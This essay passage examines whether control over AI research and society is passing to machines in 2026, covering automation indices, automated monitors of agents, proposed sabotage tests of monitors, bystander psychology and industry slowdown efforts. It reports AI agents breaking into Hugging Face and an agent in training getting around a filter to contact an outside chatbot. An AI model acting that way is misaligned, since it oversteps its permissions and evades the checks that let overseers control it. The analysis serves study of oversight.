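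At AL3, AI collaborates, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning a person gives it a general instruction and supervises while it completes most of the task. An AL5 system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. The word "leads" is misleading on its own, since a person still sets the task and supervises it.

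Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. A model might misclassify a confident progress report as leadership. It also has no record of a researcher changing a project's direction over lunch. Both errors would make AI's share look too large, though other errors could make it look too small.

The companies also publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated half of Google's new code. The two companies may not count code in the same way, so the figures don't show that Anthropic is further ahead.

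### Why a share of work is not a share of control

Anthropic says that in research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. The company compares this to an employee's career. A beginner fixes a broken button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude could do nearly all the work at the first two stages while people kept most of the control by making the decisions at the third.

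AI's share of the work can also grow without AI replacing anyone. METR (2026), in a survey of how people use AI tools, warns that extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing can inflate measures of speed. Such tasks can also inflate AI's share. If researchers complete 100 tasks and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude's share is 26%, even though the researchers have given up none of their own tasks.

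An AI system that did only 2% of a laboratory's work could still have a great deal of control if that work was choosing which experiments got computing power.

Having machines do more of the work may still put pressure on people to give up control. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing a program and reviewing it each take half the time, and AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long. Even if the writing took no time, the job would take half as long, and the only way to speed it up further would be to review less or let machines do the reviewing. It is good news that people are still checking the code, but the company has more reason to stop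 as review takes up a larger share of the time.

Machines already do much of the monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before they took effect and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system examines records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Anthropic's staff see more than those 50 cases because they also supervise agents and review code. But the figures don't show how many harmful decisions the monitor let through.

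Chan and colleagues propose measures that track control more directly. A laboratory could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a safe copy of its network and count how often the laboratory's monitors catch the sabotage. It could record AI's role in each of the laboratory's important decisions, such as whether to release a model. It could also list everything AI systems may do without human approval. Comparing this year's list with last year's would reveal permissions that had widened a little every month. The researchers rate such lists among the most feasible measures to start with. They call the difference between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". This gap can widen even when a laboratory checks as much as ever, because faster research produces more to check.

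None of the published shares shows how long a laboratory could work without AI. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who write less code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. A laboratory could test this by having one team work without AI for a week.

### Outside checks on the laboratories

Outsiders have started to check some of what Anthropic reports about itself. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

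METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the results, published on 5 November. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Employees had said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

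METR studied speed, so its report is only an indirect check on the 26%. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, which is consistent with nothing having reached AL5 on the scale. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes the work harder to check but says that publishing the details could have helped other developers go faster.

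These findings count against the claim that control over AI research has already passed to machines. People still choose the goals and can stop the work. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. In that case, people successfully overruled the process.

It is less clear whether anyone controls the pace of the whole industry. On 12 September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic was then moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show that he had lost control of the company, because he had asked for a collective slowdown, and a few weeks was not long for one to begin. Anthropic had argued in June that if one laboratory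 paused alone, another would take the lead. If that is true, each laboratory could pass every test of control over its own machines while none could slow the industry.

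## Whether societies recognise a danger in time to act

If no laboratory can slow the industry alone, people in each one who see that the industry is moving too fast also have to find out that people elsewhere see it, and then agree with them on what to do. A whole society can likewise miss the point of no return by noticing the danger too late or by taking too long to agree on a response.

### From private doubts to a decision

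Suppose ten clerks in a housing office each suspect that the machine now makes all the decisions and that their own signatures mean nothing. None of them is willing to say so first at the weekly meeting. Two would speak after hearing one colleague do so, a third would need to hear two colleagues, a fourth would need three, and so on up to the most cautious clerk, who would need to hear all nine others. The meeting therefore passes without anyone raising the problem, although all ten have noticed it.

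Now suppose one of the two boldest clerks speaks first. The other follows her, then the third, and soon all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion has changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described models of this kind in 1978. They suggest that silence is poor evidence that nobody has noticed, and that even the people involved may not foresee an outburst.

Psychologists call the clerks' situation pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with something because they wrongly believe that most others accept it. Common knowledge ends it. If a manager emails each clerk separately to say that the machine reversed 70 of their last 100 corrections, every clerk knows the figure but can't be sure that the others do. If the manager reads it aloud at the meeting, the clerks all see one another hear it, and one who brings it up no longer looks odd.

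Common knowledge of a danger is enough when everyone would act if the others did. When each person does better by holding back whatever the others do, they need a rule that somebody enforces. Every fisherman in a port may know that the cod are disappearing, and know that the others know it too, but each may go on fishing because his own catch makes little difference to the stock.

### The smoke-filled room

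In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then released smoke through a vent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarises the results in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017).

| Who was in the room | How often someone responded to the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
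| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% |

Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If each student in a group of three had been just as likely to respond, independently of the others, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). But five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Eight groups are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but chance can't explain so large a gap.

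Part of the delay was in noticing the smoke, before anyone could decide what to do about it. Students working alone noticed it in about five seconds, while those in groups took more than 20, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed silent because each felt uneasy but didn't want to look panicky, so he kept a calm face and glanced at the others, who were doing the same. According to AI researcher Katja Grace (2021), who has written at length about Yudkowsky's essay, Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that students who saw relaxed faces didn't think the smoke was dangerous at all.

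The students' inaction supports the fourth premise if Yudkowsky is right that they recognised a possible danger, and the third if Latané and Darley are right that they never recognised it. Students who stayed in the room reportedly said they had thought the smoke was probably something else. This fits Latané and Darley's explanation, but the students might also have said it out of embarrassment.

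*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that the presence of others does not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous situations and can make them more likely to help. In CCTV footage of public aggression and violence in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents.

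Smoke is much easier to mistake for something harmless than a fistfight is. A group may therefore respond well to a danger that everyone can identify and badly to one that each person has to interpret. A slow transfer of control is more like the smoke, but people could get used to it over several years, whereas the students had only minutes as the smoke filled the room.

### Whether people need an alarm

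Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain what a fire alarm does. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since alarms often ring when nothing is burning. But in his view, people who would sit and watch the smoke will leave when the alarm rings, because everyone can hear it and it creates common knowledge that they can react without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for AGI, because the signs of its approach, which he compared to smoke under a door, were "always going to be arguable". When a computer does something impressive, people can conclude that the task was easier than it looked, rather than that AI has come closer to human ability. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess by methods that were of little use for anything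 else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't expect experts to settle the argument about how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Their work would feel just as hard as AGI approached, because better tools make the old problems easy and leading researchers are paid to work on hard ones.

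At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had just been agreeing that AGI was far off when he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of a particular technology. A gradual transfer of control would give people even fewer clear warning signs, because no single step has to be impressive. If an office lets a machine approve claims under £500 and later raises the limit to £600, neither change would make the news.

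In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a time before the end when people could call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid or frightened. By the summer of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were openly discussing whether to slow down. This counts against his prediction but doesn't refute it, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant very late. He was right that experts would go on disagreeing.

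Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment slows people down, but she denies that they need an alarm before they can act. She points out that real alarms often fail to make people act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang along with the smoke, and the people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and readily obeyed a person in a vest who told them to go.

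Grace thinks groups usually escape danger by a more ordinary process, in which people's concern grows or fades as they learn more. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. She sees the same pattern in larger dangers. A few scientists worried about early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different sources. Their concern spread, despite opposition from colleagues, until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Similarly, small groups were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea that certain chemicals were thinning it. National bans followed the report.

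These cases support Grace's view that ambiguous evidence can be enough to prompt a response. They don't show how often it is enough because, as with recorded incidents, the list would leave out any danger that everyone missed. The response also has to come in time, and Grace concedes that for AI the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

She also observes that people build fire alarms and decide beforehand what they mean. People can write a cautious rule before there is any sign of danger without looking frightened, and those who follow it later can say they are only obeying the rule. For example, a housing office could decide in January to test whether its staff can do a day's work without the machine, and to reassign 50 people to manual decisions within a month if they can't. If the staff failed the test in June, the office could act without anyone having to be the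 first to sound worried.

### Resistance that gradual accounts leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people may react to AI so early and so strongly that a quiet transfer never finishes. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that in his main examples, the accounts by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, each loss of human influence leads only to further losses. He finds no feedback in which a loss makes people angry and their anger slows the next loss. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in whose 2025 model AI improves itself until it far exceeds people, openly assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

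The omission matters because resistance can change how far the transfer goes as well as how long it takes. Suppose machines start with none of a government's decisions and take over eight percentage points more each year. They will have all of them in twelve and a half years. If people also win back a tenth of the machines' share each year, that share levels off at 80%, where the yearly gains and losses are both eight points. If people win back a fifth, it levels off at 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly people would push back.

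Jedlička suggests that the resistance might come from what people believe is happening, even if they are wrong. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs may therefore matter more than whether AI caused them.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend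 on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

Feelings about AI companions could also divide people. Some would become attached to a machine that cared for them as children or kept them company in old age, and they might campaign on its behalf. Others might feel that it was limiting their freedom and could come to fight it, even if it was helpful. Psychologists use the term reactance for this urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened.

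Countries would not all respond in the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's government tightly controls its economy. Jedlička thinks their paths will probably diverge. This would make it harder for control to pass everywhere at once, and it would let people compare their own country with others. For example, a French patient whose doctor still decides on her treatment could see that her cousin's doctor in another country no longer does.

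Jedlička calls his alternative a social singularity, a sudden break in how society behaves that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives. People frightened by a forecast that machines will take control could then prevent it from coming true. The Erewhonians did this when they destroyed their machines because of a single treatise.

The Luddites in Jedlička's history are good evidence that people notice when machines threaten their livelihoods, but poor evidence that noticing is enough to stop the machines. They knew what the machines were doing to them and fought back openly, and the machines still spread. He himself says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

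He also concedes that protests against AI are still too small to stop its spread, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. If the transfer of control had become irreversible during that time, the unrest would come too late.

Someone who expects a gradual transfer can therefore accept that there will be conflict and still doubt that it will help. People tend to protest about things they can see, such as layoffs, surveillance or a new data centre. They are less likely to protest because a ministry has stopped checking the laws its software drafts. A government might even calm the protesters by paying people who lost their jobs while the ministry carried on as before, so that people won back jobs or money but none of the decisions.

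Competition could also defeat them. A country that slows down may lose industries to one that doesn't, and its voters may change their minds once they feel the effects. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider open revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. This is possible but untested. A government that depends on AI to control its citizens would at least know that they object.

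### What people did in 2026

People were publicly alarmed about AI before the incidents of 2026. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By contrast, many of the people who spoke up in the summer of 2026 were building the systems in question.

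On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 initial signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Willison later counted 1,324, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

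The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would let people deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reads it as preparation for slowing down later. A vaguely worded letter is easier to sign, so the number of names shows that many insiders are worried but not that they agree on a remedy.

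A public list of names is also a good way to create common knowledge. An engineer who had kept her doubts to herself could see that her chief scientist and people at rival companies shared them. The equivalent in the invented housing office would be ten clerks raising their hands at the same time.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI leaders that AI development may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown.

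In a true prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would keep racing even if it were certain that the others had slowed, because it could then overtake them. The laboratories would be like the fishermen and would need a rule with penalties. If each would slow down as long as the others did, they are more like the clerks, and being able to check on one another might be enough. The letter and Altman's remarks fit the clerks better, but it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody can yet meet.

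In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, and finally cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside both companies would let each know more about what the other was doing, but they have no power to make either slow down.

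Both companies also stopped some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside organisations' tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

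These pauses show that people could still stop important work, but not that they could keep the pace slow. Each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and most pauses lasted only weeks. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that the company's pause did little to slow the pace there.

The US government has imposed some binding limits on the release of models, but not on how fast companies develop them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials judged that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The government therefore effectively controlled whether the public could use these models, at least for a while.

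President Donald Trump did not extend that control to the pace of development. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, board committees and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said the country would not be putting on the brakes.

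Trump had heard the warnings and rejected them, so this was not a failure to notice. People who disagree with him can say so and vote accordingly. A society in which an elected leader makes a risky choice in public is still under human control, even if the choice turns out badly. This case would fit the fourth premise only if he or his successor later tried to slow the industry and could not.

Given all this, somebody would probably suspect that control was passing to machines. But people reacted mainly to a break-in, to agents that got past their restrictions, and to rapid progress. These are closer to an obvious danger, like the fight, than to an ambiguous one, like the smoke. People did not sign letters about quieter changes, such as a housing office no longer correcting its machine. A public that worries about AI in general may also assume that somebody is watching the offices, just as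 a student in the smoke-filled room could assume that another student would speak up.

Opinion polls could help show how far that worry extends to a loss of control. Jedlička cites surveys by Pew and YouGov as evidence that the public is divided over AI's effects on jobs and trust, but people can worry about their jobs without thinking about who makes decisions at their bank. A pollster could ask people whether a person or a machine decides on loans at their bank, and compare the answers with the bank's records. She could also ask whether they worry about losing control to AI, and what share of their neighbours they think do. If 70% were worried but people guessed that only 30% of their neighbours were, the concern would be widespread but not common knowledge, and publishing the result might change what people were willing to say.

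We can't tell from polls whether a decision to slow down would work. Anthropic obeyed when export controls made two of its models unavailable for several weeks. An order that restricted training for years and left foreign competitors free to continue would be a much harder test, and no government has yet issued one.
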